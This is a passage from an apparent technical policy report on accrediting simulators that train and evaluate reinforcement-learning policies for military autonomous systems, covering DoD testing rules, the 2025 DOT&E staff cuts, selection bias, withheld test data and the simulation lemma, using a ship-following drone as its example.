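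Training simulators are another gap. Manual 5000.102 covers simulators that deliver results for record in place of required live data, or that support the delivery of those results. A simulator that a developer uses only to train a policy isn't obviously covered, even if it strongly shapes the system that is later tested. Instruction 5000.61 is broad enough to cover it, but has no criteria for deciding whether a simulator is good enough for training.

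A third problem is that the manual's definition of systematic uncertainty assumes a constant error. In the invented example from the first section, the same simulator was off by 1 percentage point for a hand-written autopilot and by 29 points for a policy that had trained in it. The error depends on which policy is flying and can change every time the developer retrains. A team that measured the error with the autopilot could therefore report a small systematic uncertainty in good faith and be badly wrong about the policy. The manual offers some protection by requiring live data to be directly comparable to the runs for record, so a careful agency could argue that flights by the autopilot are not comparable to runs by the policy.

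A related weakness of Manual 5000.101 is that it doesn't require anyone to search for simulator errors that a policy could exploit. It directs testers to focus accreditation on how faithfully the simulated environment represents the system's performance and its surroundings. That focus is sensible for finding average errors, but a simulator can be faithful almost everywhere and still contain one bug that a policy learns to exploit in training, like the missing glare below 5 meters. The manual does require testers to characterize emergent behavior, meaning unexpected patterns that nobody programmed, and they could look for artifact exploitation as part of that work. But for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, that requirement also falls under the exclusion.

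The rules also give little guidance on data. Instruction 5000.61 requires verification, validation and accreditation of a simulator's associated data as well as the simulator itself. The record must include at least the data's sources, dates and descriptive information. The instruction gives no method for judging whether the data are good enough, so a program with a million simulated infrared frames must accredit them using criteria it works out itself.

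### What changed in 2025 and 2026

DOT&E lost most of its civilian staff less than six months after it issued the manuals. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (May 27, 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require and to continue with 30 civilian positions. The office had 89 civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

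The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although GAO found that several factors contributed. The list covers especially few programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. As of February 2026, it included only 15 of about 110 such programs, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

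The accreditation procedure in Manual 5000.102 still applies to programs that are not on DOT&E's oversight list, but DOT&E does not have to review their plans or check their results, so the service's own operational test agency accredits the simulator without a second independent review. A small uncrewed aircraft would probably be off the list, since programs are generally added for their cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, or a critical role in combat.

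DOT&E still used its powers over the programs it kept. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E rejected only one test plan and one test master plan, both because the program lacked the resources to accredit its simulators. It judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations and listed inadequate simulation among the reasons the others fell short. The fiscal year ended in September 2025, so these results include only about four months after the cuts.

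The department also reformed how it buys weapons in November 2025. In a blog post, Blank (2025) calls the reforms the biggest in 60 years. They favor fast delivery and commercial products over custom designs, and Congress wrote them into law that December. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, the department replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and amended its main instruction on acquisition pathways in April. For accreditation, the preference for commercial products probably means that more programs will depend on simulators that a company built for itself and may not want to open to the government.

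The department's 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy continued in this direction. Sealevel's *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI*, an article by a hardware vendor, describes the strategy as a move from writing guidance to rapid execution. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the memorandum's aims, which include faster adoption and assurance that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable".

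The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days from June 5, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, which set a deadline of September 3. It also requires a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should first check whether the department has replaced it.

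AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarizes a provision on notification of waivers to the directive. The provision extends an earlier law to cover legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

The accreditation rules have changed much less. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no amendments to either manual in July 2026, and Instruction 5000.61 was unchanged in September. The department still cites Instruction 5000.98 as governing in an instruction it issued under its new name. Programs in December 2026 should therefore assume that the 2024 rules apply in full, including the exclusion of reinforcement learning. The rules may change, because DOT&E has announced that it will "reexamine and overhaul" its testing rules, guidance and manuals.

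### Too thin or too slow?

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that DOT&E duplicated other offices' work, which affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Critics outside the department's leadership also want faster testing. In *Weapon Systems Testing*, Oakley (2026) writes that the department needs to update its testing rules to support its modernization efforts. Oakley, who directs GAO's work on defense acquisition, also signed its report on the DOT&E cuts.

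This argument applies especially to learning systems, because a developer may retrain a policy every week, whereas Manual 5000.102 requires a validation plan to reach DOT&E 30 days in advance. A team that followed this schedule for every new version could easily get accreditation for a policy it had already discarded. DOT&E wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that useful data arrive earlier.

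Other critics worry about what faster testing could miss. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It also reports that DOT&E's remaining staff have taken on more programs, some in areas of warfare where they lack expertise, though GAO credits the reorganization with streamlining some processes. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a weaker Directive 3000.09 would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.

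The public record contains more evidence for the second complaint, at least for simulators. DOT&E issued only two rejections in fiscal 2025, which suggests that it doesn't block many programs, and both programs had failed to provide enough resources for accreditation. The number of rejections doesn't measure delay, however, and a program can lose months negotiating before DOT&E approves its plan.

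The two complaints are also more compatible than they sound. Neither a shorter review nor more reviewers would give a test agency a way to judge a simulator that has trained the policy under test. As long as the manual excludes reinforcement learning, each program has to work out its own standard of evidence with its testers, which is slow and may still produce a weak standard. A short procedure for these systems, even a provisional one, could save time and close the most obvious gap.

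## Should training use and evaluation use be accredited separately?

Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, every accreditation covers one specific intended use. Training a policy and estimating its success rate are different uses, so a program that does both in simulation needs two accreditations, even if it uses the same software. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests that the developmental test office check early whether simulators that will "either train or evaluate" an AI system have had enough verification, validation and accreditation. It doesn't explain how the two accreditations should differ.

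### Two intended-use statements

For the ship-following aircraft, the two intended-use statements that the instruction requires could read like this:

- Training use: The simulator will produce flight policies that find a frigate-sized ship and keep it in view for 20 minutes, at night, in waves of up to two meters. The developer will run a million episodes, many at once and faster than real time, and will vary wind, drag, wave height and camera noise more widely than they vary at sea. The output is a set of policy parameters. Nobody may cite the scores from these episodes as evidence of the aircraft's performance.
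- Evaluation use: The simulator will estimate, for a fielding decision, how often one named software version completes the same task. The operational test agency will run the exact flight software through 5,000 flights, with weather and ship movements as frequent as they are in service. The output is a success rate for each range of wave heights, with its statistical and systematic uncertainty.

The ban on citing training scores has a precedent in Manual 5000.102, which requires a summary of proper and improper uses for simulators critical to operational testing.

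The two uses lead to different standards. The figures here are invented, apart from the running times, which follow from the statements.

| | Training use | Evaluation use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | A trial policy trained in the simulator succeeds in at least 70 percent of flights in a separate simulator, and the policy can't reach any known artifact | Simulated and live success rates for the policy under test agree to within 5 percentage points |
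| Required fidelity | Can be coarse, or wrong on purpose, where the errors don't reward bad flying | Accurate wherever the tested policy flies, with conditions at their real frequencies |
| Speed | About 2,000 simulated hours per hour, to finish a million episodes in a week | Real time is enough, since 100 copies finish 5,000 flights in 17 hours |
| Cost of an error | Wasted computing and a weak policy, if later tests catch it | The department fields an aircraft that loses its target, or rejects a good one |

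Developers can deliberately make a training simulator inaccurate to give a policy more practice in difficult situations. Suppose ships turn hard in 5 percent of real missions, but the developer makes them turn hard in half of all training episodes. A policy that follows 90 percent of steady ships and 60 percent of turning ones would succeed in 75 percent of training episodes and 88.5 percent of real missions. The training mix may well produce a better policy, but the success rate in training is not a usable estimate of the success rate in real missions.

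Accreditation for evaluation doesn't cover training either, even though evaluation usually needs more accuracy. The missing glare below 5 meters would not affect an evaluation of a high-flying autopilot, but it could ruin a policy in training. The AI guidebook similarly warns that simulators the department accredited for conventional software need further testing before they can be used with a machine-learning system, which may be sensitive to features that people and ordinary software ignore. It adds that this work can be expensive and may not succeed.

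### Will later tests catch a bad policy?

A developer could object that the training simulator hardly needs accreditation. Training only produces a candidate, and a bad candidate will fail the evaluation, wasting some computing time. This argument is reasonable, and the instruction's principle that effort should match risk supports it. But the argument depends on two conditions.

The later tests have to be independent of the training simulator. If the evaluation simulator uses the same camera model, and so also leaves out the glare, a policy that skims the waves will pass.

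The tests also have to cover the conditions that matter. Suppose the policy has a defect that appears in 2 percent of missions. Thirty live flights have only a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them, and testers might dismiss a single failure as bad luck. The program would have to rely on the evaluation simulator for rare conditions, and would rely on it more if the training simulator had a lighter review.

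Repeated testing weakens the argument further. When a policy fails, the developer retrains and submits another. If each inadequate policy has a 10 percent chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven passes is 52 percent. This can happen even if the developer never sees the test scenarios and learns only whether each policy passed.

A program with a separate evaluation simulator and plenty of live flights could probably manage with a short review of its training simulator. The review would record the version, the reward formula, the randomization ranges and the known artifacts. A program that evaluates in its training simulator would have to show that the simulator is accurate in every state the policy could reach, which is much harder. Writing two accreditation reports for the same software wouldn't remove this requirement, because training and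 evaluation would still share every error.

### How much selection inflates a score

Selecting the policy with the highest simulated score tends to overstate how well that policy performs. Suppose a developer trains 50 policies, all of which truly succeed in 80 percent of missions. The simulator reports a success rate of 80 + eᵢ percent for policy i, where the error eᵢ is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The simulator is right on average, so a validation team that checked policies at random would find no bias.

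The developer submits the policy with the highest score. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the winner is

80 + 2.25 × 5 ≈ 91 percent.

Now a tester runs the winner in a second simulator. If the errors of the two simulators have a correlation of ρ and the same spread, the second simulator repeats on average a fraction ρ of the first one's error:

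expected second score = 80 + ρ × 11.25

The second simulator reports about 87 percent if the correlation is 0.6, and the correct 80 percent if the errors are independent. A drop from 91 to 87 leaves more than half of the inflation in place, though it looks like a successful check with a small correction. Live flights may not reveal the remaining inflation either, because the standard error of a success rate from 30 flights is about 7 points, roughly the same size.

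The calculation assumes normal errors, an equal spread for all policies and both simulators, and no sampling noise, meaning that each policy flies enough simulated missions for chance to be negligible. It also assumes that the errors for different policies are independent. Real programs will break all of these assumptions to some extent:

- If each policy flies only 100 missions, sampling noise adds another 4 points of standard deviation and the winner's expected score rises to 94. Running the winner again in the same simulator with new random numbers would give about 89. That removes the noise but not the simulator's error.
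- Policies from the same training method probably share some errors. If the errors of any two policies had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected score would fall to 88.
- An exploited artifact may produce an error of 30 points in a single policy, which a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 would practically never do. The inflation could then be much larger.

Real policies also differ in quality, so selection tends to find a better policy than average. If their true success rates had a standard deviation of 3 points around 80, the winner would score 93 on average but truly succeed in about 83.5 percent of missions, so the developer would overstate its success rate by almost 10 points. In the second simulator, with its correlation of 0.6, the winner would score 89.

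Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result about training itself. Suppose a developer draws n sets of simulator parameters at random and looks for the policy with the best average score over them. In expectation, this best average is at least as high as the best score that any policy could achieve over all possible parameters:

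E[max over π of (average score of π on the n draws)] ≥ max over π of E[score of π]

Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimization bias. It arises even when the errors in the parameters are unbiased, and the proof doesn't assume they are normally distributed. They also showed that the expected bias never increases with the number of parameter sets, so training on more of them tends to help. Their algorithm estimates how far a policy is from the best possible one and stops training when the estimate is small enough. Without further training, policies trained this way worked on two laboratory devices, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole.

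The proof assumes that the real system's parameters come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. For the ship-following aircraft, more draws of the drag coefficient would reduce the inflation from drag but wouldn't account for the missing glare, which isn't a parameter.

### What testers should withhold

Machine-learning practitioners have long handled the same problem in datasets by withholding some data from the developer. Manual 5000.101 sets out four kinds of data. One of them, validation data, has nothing to do with validating a simulator, despite its name.

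| Data | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model. Testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Checks progress during training and helps the developer tune settings, such as the size of the model | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished model. Developers and testers share it so that they evaluate consistently | Yes |
| Independent test | Measures operational performance, including with erroneous inputs and unfamiliar conditions | No |

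The independent test data must not share any examples with the other three sets, and should grow over time. The program manager and the test organizations set up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets. The operational test agency must then hold back the data for its own tests. According to the AI guidebook, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, and may divide that portion again to make independent test sets. The guidebook recommends that testers help divide the data.

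This works well for the ship detector. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, so its rules on data don't formally apply to the flight policy, and it isn't obvious how they would. The policy has no fixed dataset to divide, since the simulator produces new data in response to the policy's actions.

The manual leaves a gap even for the detector. It allows independent test data to be synthetic, and its rule against shared examples applies to individual examples, not to their source. A tester could meet that rule by rendering 10,000 new frames in the training simulator, with new ships and new weather. If the renderer draws a crisp outline around every hull, the new frames will have that outline too.

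Testers could withhold scenarios, such as ship tracks and combinations of weather, or parameter values, such as a range of drag coefficients or noise levels. They could also withhold a whole simulator with different physics and rendering code.

The selection example gives a way to compare these. Suppose 20 percent of the variance in the simulator's error comes from the particular scenarios, 20 percent from parameter values, 40 percent from equations that a separate simulator would replace, and 20 percent from source data that both simulators use. The correlation ρ is then the share of this variance that remains in the withheld test.

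| What the testers withhold | What it can expose | ρ | Expected score of the winner (truth: 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1 | 91 |
| Scenarios | Memorized ship tracks | 0.8 | 89 |
| Scenarios and parameter values | Tricks that depend on one value of drag or noise | 0.6 | 87 |
| A separate simulator | Most errors in the equations, but not those in shared source data | 0.2 | 82 |

The shares are invented, and a real program would need live data to measure them, but the order of the rows should hold in most programs. That order suggests that a separate simulator is the closest equivalent to independent test data. It is also the most expensive option, and it is unclear who would own it. Withheld scenarios cost very little, so there is no good reason to skip them.

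The choice of simulator can change whether driving software passes a test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three learned lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-meter road with three curves, the car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. On average, 47 percent of the failures found by searching with a single simulator also occurred in the others. That share rose to 70 percent when the search ran each candidate road in two simulators. Different physics explains only part of the disagreement, because a driving simulator can also give different results when it runs the same test twice.

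An earlier study, *Two is Better Than One* (2023), found that two simulators together predicted failures in a third better than either did alone. The third simulator closely models a small-scale real car. The study multiplies the failure probabilities from the first two, so a road with a failure probability of 90 percent in one and 10 percent in the other gets a combined score of 9 percent.

Both methods favor failures on which the simulators agree. That helps a developer avoid wasting time on false alarms, but it is a poor rule for accreditation, where the greater danger is a simulated success that won't happen at sea. If the ship-following policy fails only in the separate simulator, that simulator may be the only one with realistic glare, so testers should check the condition in a live flight. Manual 5000.101 lends some support to this approach, since its example methods include differential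 testing, which compares similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault.

### Accrediting synthetic training data

A simulator that renders training frames for the ship detector is also in training use, but in this case the accreditor has a fixed dataset to examine. The AI guidebook defines synthetic data broadly, to include altered or blended real examples, filled-in missing values and the output of accredited simulators. It calls for accrediting both the data and the simulator that generated them, and describes accrediting the data as "particularly challenging".

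A detector trained on synthetic frames will work on real ones only if both contain the patterns it relies on, but usually nobody knows in advance which patterns those will be. The guidebook advises teams to check that the real and synthetic data are statistically similar, and then to watch during training for a growing gap in the detector's performance between the two.

One check it suggests is principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. A team runs the analysis separately on the real and synthetic frames. Very different results suggest a flaw in how the simulator generates data, but similar results are weaker evidence that the simulator is sound. The analysis ranks patterns by how much they vary, whereas a detector uses whatever patterns help it find ships. A thin outline around each hull might account for a tiny part of the variation between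 frames and still be the main thing the detector learns.

The guidebook also suggests using explanation tools, which estimate which parts of an input most affect a model's output, on real and synthetic frames separately. This check is more likely to find the outline because it examines what the detector uses. But it requires a trained detector, so the team can't complete the accreditation before training begins. A sensible procedure would be to approve the data provisionally, train a trial detector, and test it on real frames that the developer has never seen.

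It is less clear who should make the accreditation decision. Under the guidebook, testers are expected to insist on accrediting any data used for independent tests, but in other cases it says only that they may be the accrediting authority.

### Combining evidence from several levels of fidelity

A program that separates training from evaluation gets results from several sources, such as a fast training simulator, a slower one that runs the flight software, perhaps a laboratory rig with the real camera, and live flights. Using these together is called multi-fidelity testing. The AI guidebook suggests a series of simulators of increasing fidelity, in which the more detailed ones check the simpler ones. It quotes advice that the detailed simulators should specifically test the known simplifications in the simpler ones. This is useful, but it doesn't address simplifications that nobody has noticed.

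Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue that testers should treat all models and tests as one "body of evidence". They recommend five steps:

1. Summarize the developer's test data in a form that the government can see.
2. Document the fidelity of each model and the conditions of each test.
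3. Work out how the models and test data relate to each other.
4. Combine tests that look inside the software with tests that use only its inputs and outputs.
5. Develop mathematical methods to integrate the results.

The paper's example is software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. The researchers lowered the fidelity by blurring the video or using a drone with a worse camera. A summary map of the errors showed that most missed or wrong detections were near the edges of the picture. A test agency could learn this without access to the developer's private data. But the paper proposes a procedure that has not been tested, and it leaves the fifth step mostly to future work.

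For a single number, such as the average share of a flight with the ship in frame, statisticians already have a suitable method, called control variates. The team recreates every live flight in the simulator, with the same wind, waves and ship track, and calculates

estimate = L + c × (S_all − S_paired)

L is the average over the live flights, S_paired is the average over their simulated copies, and S_all is the average over a much larger number of simulated flights. The weight c depends on how closely the simulator follows reality from flight to flight.

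Suppose the ship is in frame for 74 percent of the time in the 30 live flights, 85 percent in their simulated copies and 87 percent in 10,000 simulated flights. The simulator's score is about 11 points too high, but the 2-point gap between the two simulated results suggests that the 30 live flights were slightly harder than usual. With c = 1, the estimate is therefore 74 + 2 = 76 percent. If live and simulated results have a correlation of 0.7 from flight to flight, the best choice of c gives about the same precision as 59 live flights would. If the policy exploits an artifact, the correlation will probably be lower and the simulator will add little, but its inflated score won't pull the estimate upward.

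This would let a program use simulated results without first showing that the simulator is accurate for the policy, which could be very valuable for learned systems. But the requirements are strict. The live flights have to be a random sample of the conditions in service, and test ranges usually avoid the most dangerous ones. The flights also have to use the policy that the program intends to field.

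## How can a simulator be validated where a learned policy actually goes?

Testers usually validate a simulator by comparing it with live data at points spread across the operational envelope. A learned policy may spend much of its time in a small part of that envelope, and training tends to push it toward the parts where the simulator overestimates its performance. Visited-state validation therefore weights each region by how often the policy visits it. However, testers can't know how often the policy will visit each region in the real world until it has flown there.

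### Test points spread across the envelope

The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook describes several space-filling designs, which are sets of test points that leave as few gaps as possible. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. A Latin hypercube design with 10 points divides each factor's range into 10 equal intervals and puts one point in each. The guidebook's rule of thumb is at least 10 runs per factor, and more if the simulator's output changes rapidly. If the ship-following program varied wave height, wind speed, haze, starting range and ship speed, it would need at least 50 simulated runs. Testing it with two ship types, each by day and by night, would raise the minimum to 200, because each of the four combinations would need its own 50 runs.

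The guidebook recommends these designs mainly for exploring how a simulator with little or no randomness behaves. For comparisons with live data, it prefers classical designs, in which testers set each factor to a few chosen levels, or a hybrid of the two. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102 includes space-filling designs among the techniques for determining the data needed for validation, and says the matched live and simulated tests should span as much of the operational space as possible. All these designs base their test points on the envelope rather than on how a particular policy flies, which is reasonable when nobody knows where the simulator's errors are.

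The factors in such a design are conditions that testers can set. Height above the water would probably not be one of them, because the policy chooses it. A team could therefore test every combination of wind and waves with the conventional autopilot and never fly below 5 meters, where the camera model leaves out the glare.

An example with invented figures shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose the simulator overstates the success rate by 30 percentage points in 5 percent of the envelope and is accurate everywhere else. A check spread evenly over the envelope finds an average error of

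0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points,

which would meet most acceptance criteria. If the outcome of 40 percent of a policy's missions depends on what happens in the inaccurate region, the simulator overstates that policy's success rate by

0.40 × 30 = 12 points.

Live flights might not reveal the problem either. If the program picked the conditions for its 30 flights at random from the envelope, there would be a 21 percent chance that none of them fell in the inaccurate region.

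The guidebook also includes a way to score how well the live data cover the intended use. It is part of a framework called Model Validation Levels, which rates trust in a simulator from 0 to 9, and which Stafford, Provost and Jones (2025), in *Model validation levels*, present as a way to automate validation. The rating depends on how closely the simulator agrees with the referent, how authoritative the referent is (expert judgment ranks lowest, data from real operations highest), and scope coverage:

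scope coverage = volume coverage × density coverage

Volume coverage measures how much of the intended region the data span, and density coverage measures how closely the data fill it. If the ship-following program flew only at the extremes of wind and wave height, it would have high volume coverage and low density coverage. Thirty flights in light winds and low waves would have the opposite problem. The framework multiplies the two scores, so a very poor score on one keeps the result low even when the other is good.

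Neither measure accounts for where the policy goes. Suppose the agreement score is 1 in the accurate 95 percent of the envelope and 0 in the rest, but 40 percent of the policy's missions are won or lost in the inaccurate region. The plain average is 0.95, while the average weighted by where missions are won or lost is 0.60. The framework scores agreement separately for each combination of inputs, so a program could calculate both averages from the same data if it had at least one live test point in the inaccurate region.

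### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, relates a simulator's errors over a single time step to its error in a policy's total score. One form of it shows exactly how the error in the total score depends on the states the policy visits.

Let s be a state, a the action that the policy takes there, and s′ the state one step later. Let r(s, a) be the reward for that step, and γ the number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. V(s) is the policy's value in the real world, meaning the average total reward it will collect from state s onward, with later rewards discounted by γ. V̂(s) is its value in the simulator. If both use the same reward formula, then

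V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′) over real next states

V̂(s) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V̂(s′) over simulated next states

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward. The remaining difference has two sources. The simulator may predict the wrong next state, and it may also put the wrong value on a next state that it predicts correctly. To separate them, define the one-step gap as

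g(s, a) = average of V̂(s′) over real next states − average of V̂(s′) over simulated next states

Both averages use the simulator's own values, so g measures only the error in predicting the next state, expressed in points of future score. The subtraction then becomes

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × g(s, a) + γ × average of [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] over real next states

The last term is the same difference one step later, so the equation applies to it again, and to the step after that. Writing g₀, g₁, g₂ for the gaps at successive steps of a real mission gives

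real value − simulated value = average of (γg₀ + γ²g₁ + γ³g₂ + …)

The weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1 − γ), so this is the same as

real value − simulated value = γ/(1 − γ) × average of g(s, a) over the states and actions that the policy visits in reality

In this average, step t of a mission has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so late steps can count for very little. If γ is 0.99 and the policy acts once per second, a step five minutes into a mission has about 5 percent of the first step's weight. A state that the policy never visits has no weight, however badly the simulator represents it. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the lemma as an exact equality, with an extra term for when the two reward formulas differ.

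For the ship-following aircraft, suppose the policy acts once per second, γ is 0.99, and the reward is 1 point for each second with the ship in frame. A perfect score is 100 points, and γ/(1 − γ) is 99. Suppose also that in the region where the simulator is missing the glare, the chance of losing the ship in any second is 2 percent for the real aircraft and 1 percent for the simulated one, and that losing the ship lowers the future score by 50 points. The gap g there is −0.01 × 50 = −0.5 points. If the policy spends 40 percent of its weighted time in that region and the simulator is accurate elsewhere, the average gap is −0.2, and the real score is 99 × 0.2 = 19.8 points below the simulated one. For a policy that spends 5 percent of its weighted time there, the difference is about 2.5 points. An error of one percentage point per second would be almost impossible to notice in a few minutes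 of flight, but it can reduce the score by about a fifth of the maximum.

The original lemma, published by Kearns and Singh in 2002, uses the largest one-step error anywhere to set a limit that holds for every policy. It requires no knowledge of where a policy goes, but the limit can be extremely loose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the lemma lets errors accumulate until they account for a total probability greater than 1. In the example above, the original limit on the difference between real and simulated scores is 99 points out of 100. Lobel and Parr's replacement, the tightest limit possible from the same information, is just under 50 points, which is about the error of a policy that never leaves the bad region. Even this limit is hard to use because it depends on the largest error over all states and actions, which *A Survey on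 Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes is not easy to assess in practice.

### Locating the errors with flight records

Testers can also use the lemma to learn more from each live flight than whether it succeeded. For every second of a recorded flight, they can load the recorded state and command into the simulator, run it one step many times, and compare the predictions with what the aircraft did. To turn the difference into points, they run simulated missions onward from the recorded next state and from the predicted ones, and compare the results. A 20-minute flight provides 1,200 such comparisons, and 30 flights provide 36,000.

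These comparisons show where the difference between the real score and the simulator's predicted score arises. If most of it comes from seconds spent below 5 meters, the developer knows to examine what the simulator does at that height. The comparisons do not make the overall estimate more precise. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the discounted gaps from one flight add up to the flight's real score minus the score that the simulator predicts from the same starting point.

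One-step comparisons also remain useful after retraining. A success rate measures the policy that flew the missions, so it goes out of date when the developer trains a new one. A record of how the aircraft responded to a command in a given state is evidence about the aircraft and the sea, whichever policy gave the command. The program can reuse that record to check the simulator wherever the new policy visits similar states.

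The main obstacle is that a recorded flight does not contain the full state. The aircraft's instruments don't measure every gust or wave, so testers would have to estimate the rest, and a bad estimate would look like a simulator error. Comparing real and rendered camera frames is even harder, since small differences in an image may or may not affect the detector.

### Finding the visited states before the live tests

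The lemma's average is over the states that the policy visits in reality, which testers can learn only from live flights. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". To guarantee that a simulator is accurate for a policy, a team needs data from the states that policy will visit, but it has to collect the data before it knows the policy.

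Dann and colleagues measure the mismatch with a coverage constant, κ. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often the policy visits it by how often it appears in the test data, and κ is the largest of these ratios. The policy's error is at most κ times the average error over the test data. In the first example, the policy's missions depend on the inaccurate region 40 percent of the time, while 5 percent of the evenly spread test points fall there, so κ is 8. The average error over the test data is 1.5 points, which makes the limit 8 × 1.5 = 12 points. The actual error reaches this limit because all of it lies in that region. If a policy visits a state that is missing from the test data, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

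Retraining the policy can change κ even if the simulator stays the same. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning includes a version of the lemma that divides the error into two parts. One part comes from the simulator's inaccuracy on its own data, and the other comes from the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. If a new version of the ship-following policy depended on the inaccurate region in 60 percent of its missions, the simulator would overstate its success rate by 18 points instead of 12.

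One remedy is to alternate between improving the policy and improving the simulator. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the problem starts: if the data rarely include some region, a simulator fitted to them may underestimate the cost of going there, and the policy learns to go there. They propose the following procedure:

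1. Fit a simulator to some initial data and train a policy in it.
2. Collect new real data, half of it from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert pilot's flights.
3. Refit the simulator to all the data so far and train a new policy.
4. Repeat.

Without the exploration data, the simulator might become accurate only where the current policy flies, and training might miss a better way to fly. Ross and Bagnell prove that if training works well in each round, either the procedure finds a policy about as good as any that stays close to the exploration data, or no simulator of the chosen type can fit the combined data well. In the second case, the developer needs better equations, because data from more flights won't fix the poor fit.

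Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing at the center. Their procedure produced policies that hovered well with each of three sources of exploration data, whereas fitting the simulator to a single fixed dataset worked with only one. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then stopped improving. However, the hovering experiments took 50 or 100 rounds, more than a program with 30 live flights could run.

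A program could still manage one or two rounds. The ship-following developer might fly the first policy 6 times, correct the simulator and retrain the policy, then repeat the process once. The program would then freeze both the simulator and the policy and use the remaining 18 flights for validation, so all 18 would be flights of the policy it intends to field. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102 already requires a loop of prediction, live test and refinement, though it describes updating the simulator, not retraining a policy. The manual also bans validating a simulator with the data that shaped it, so the 12 earlier flights can't count toward the final comparison.

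Testers can also use the simulator to decide where to fly. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a counterpart to the lemma in which the average runs over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, which testers can list before any live flight. This version gives only an upper limit on the error, and the limit is too loose to serve as an estimate. If the policy spends 40 percent of its simulated time in the region with the missing glare, the limit is 79 points, while the actual error is about 20. The result does support focusing live tests on the states that the policy visits often in simulation.

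For the ship-following aircraft, testers could run 10,000 simulated missions with the frozen policy and record the height, speed, range and viewing angle every second. They would probably notice at once that the policy spends 40 percent of its time near the water. They could then spend a similar share of live flight time at low altitude, either by choosing weather and ship movements that lead the simulated policy there, or by having a safety pilot hand control to the policy at a height and range taken from the simulation. The glare would appear in these flights, and the simulator would correctly fail the comparison at low altitude.

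This method misses states that only the real aircraft reaches, such as the interceptor's turns back toward a target that it had already passed.

Dann and colleagues suggest also training a second policy to look for the simulator's errors. Its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's one-step error, so it learns to reach states where the simulator is wrong. The developer then uses data from those states to improve the simulator. They prove that the simulator's error for any policy is at most a constant times the highest total reward such an error-seeking policy could earn.

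On five simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in sensitive regions, such as those where a robot's foot meets the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On one task, a pendulum, error in the sensitive regions fell by more than half while the average error rose, so judging a simulator by its average error can mislead. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained only in the improved simulators performed nearly as well as possible, while policies trained in conventionally fitted ones failed on three of the four.

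In all these experiments, another simulator stood in for the real world. The four-task test used a million steps of it, which would be 278 hours of flying at one step per second. It would also be dangerous to fly an aircraft under a policy that seeks out conditions in which its simulator is wrong. A program could more safely use the error-seeking policy to find where its fast training simulator and a more detailed one differ most, and fly only those conditions. This would miss any error that the two simulators share.

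### Flagging states far from the validated data

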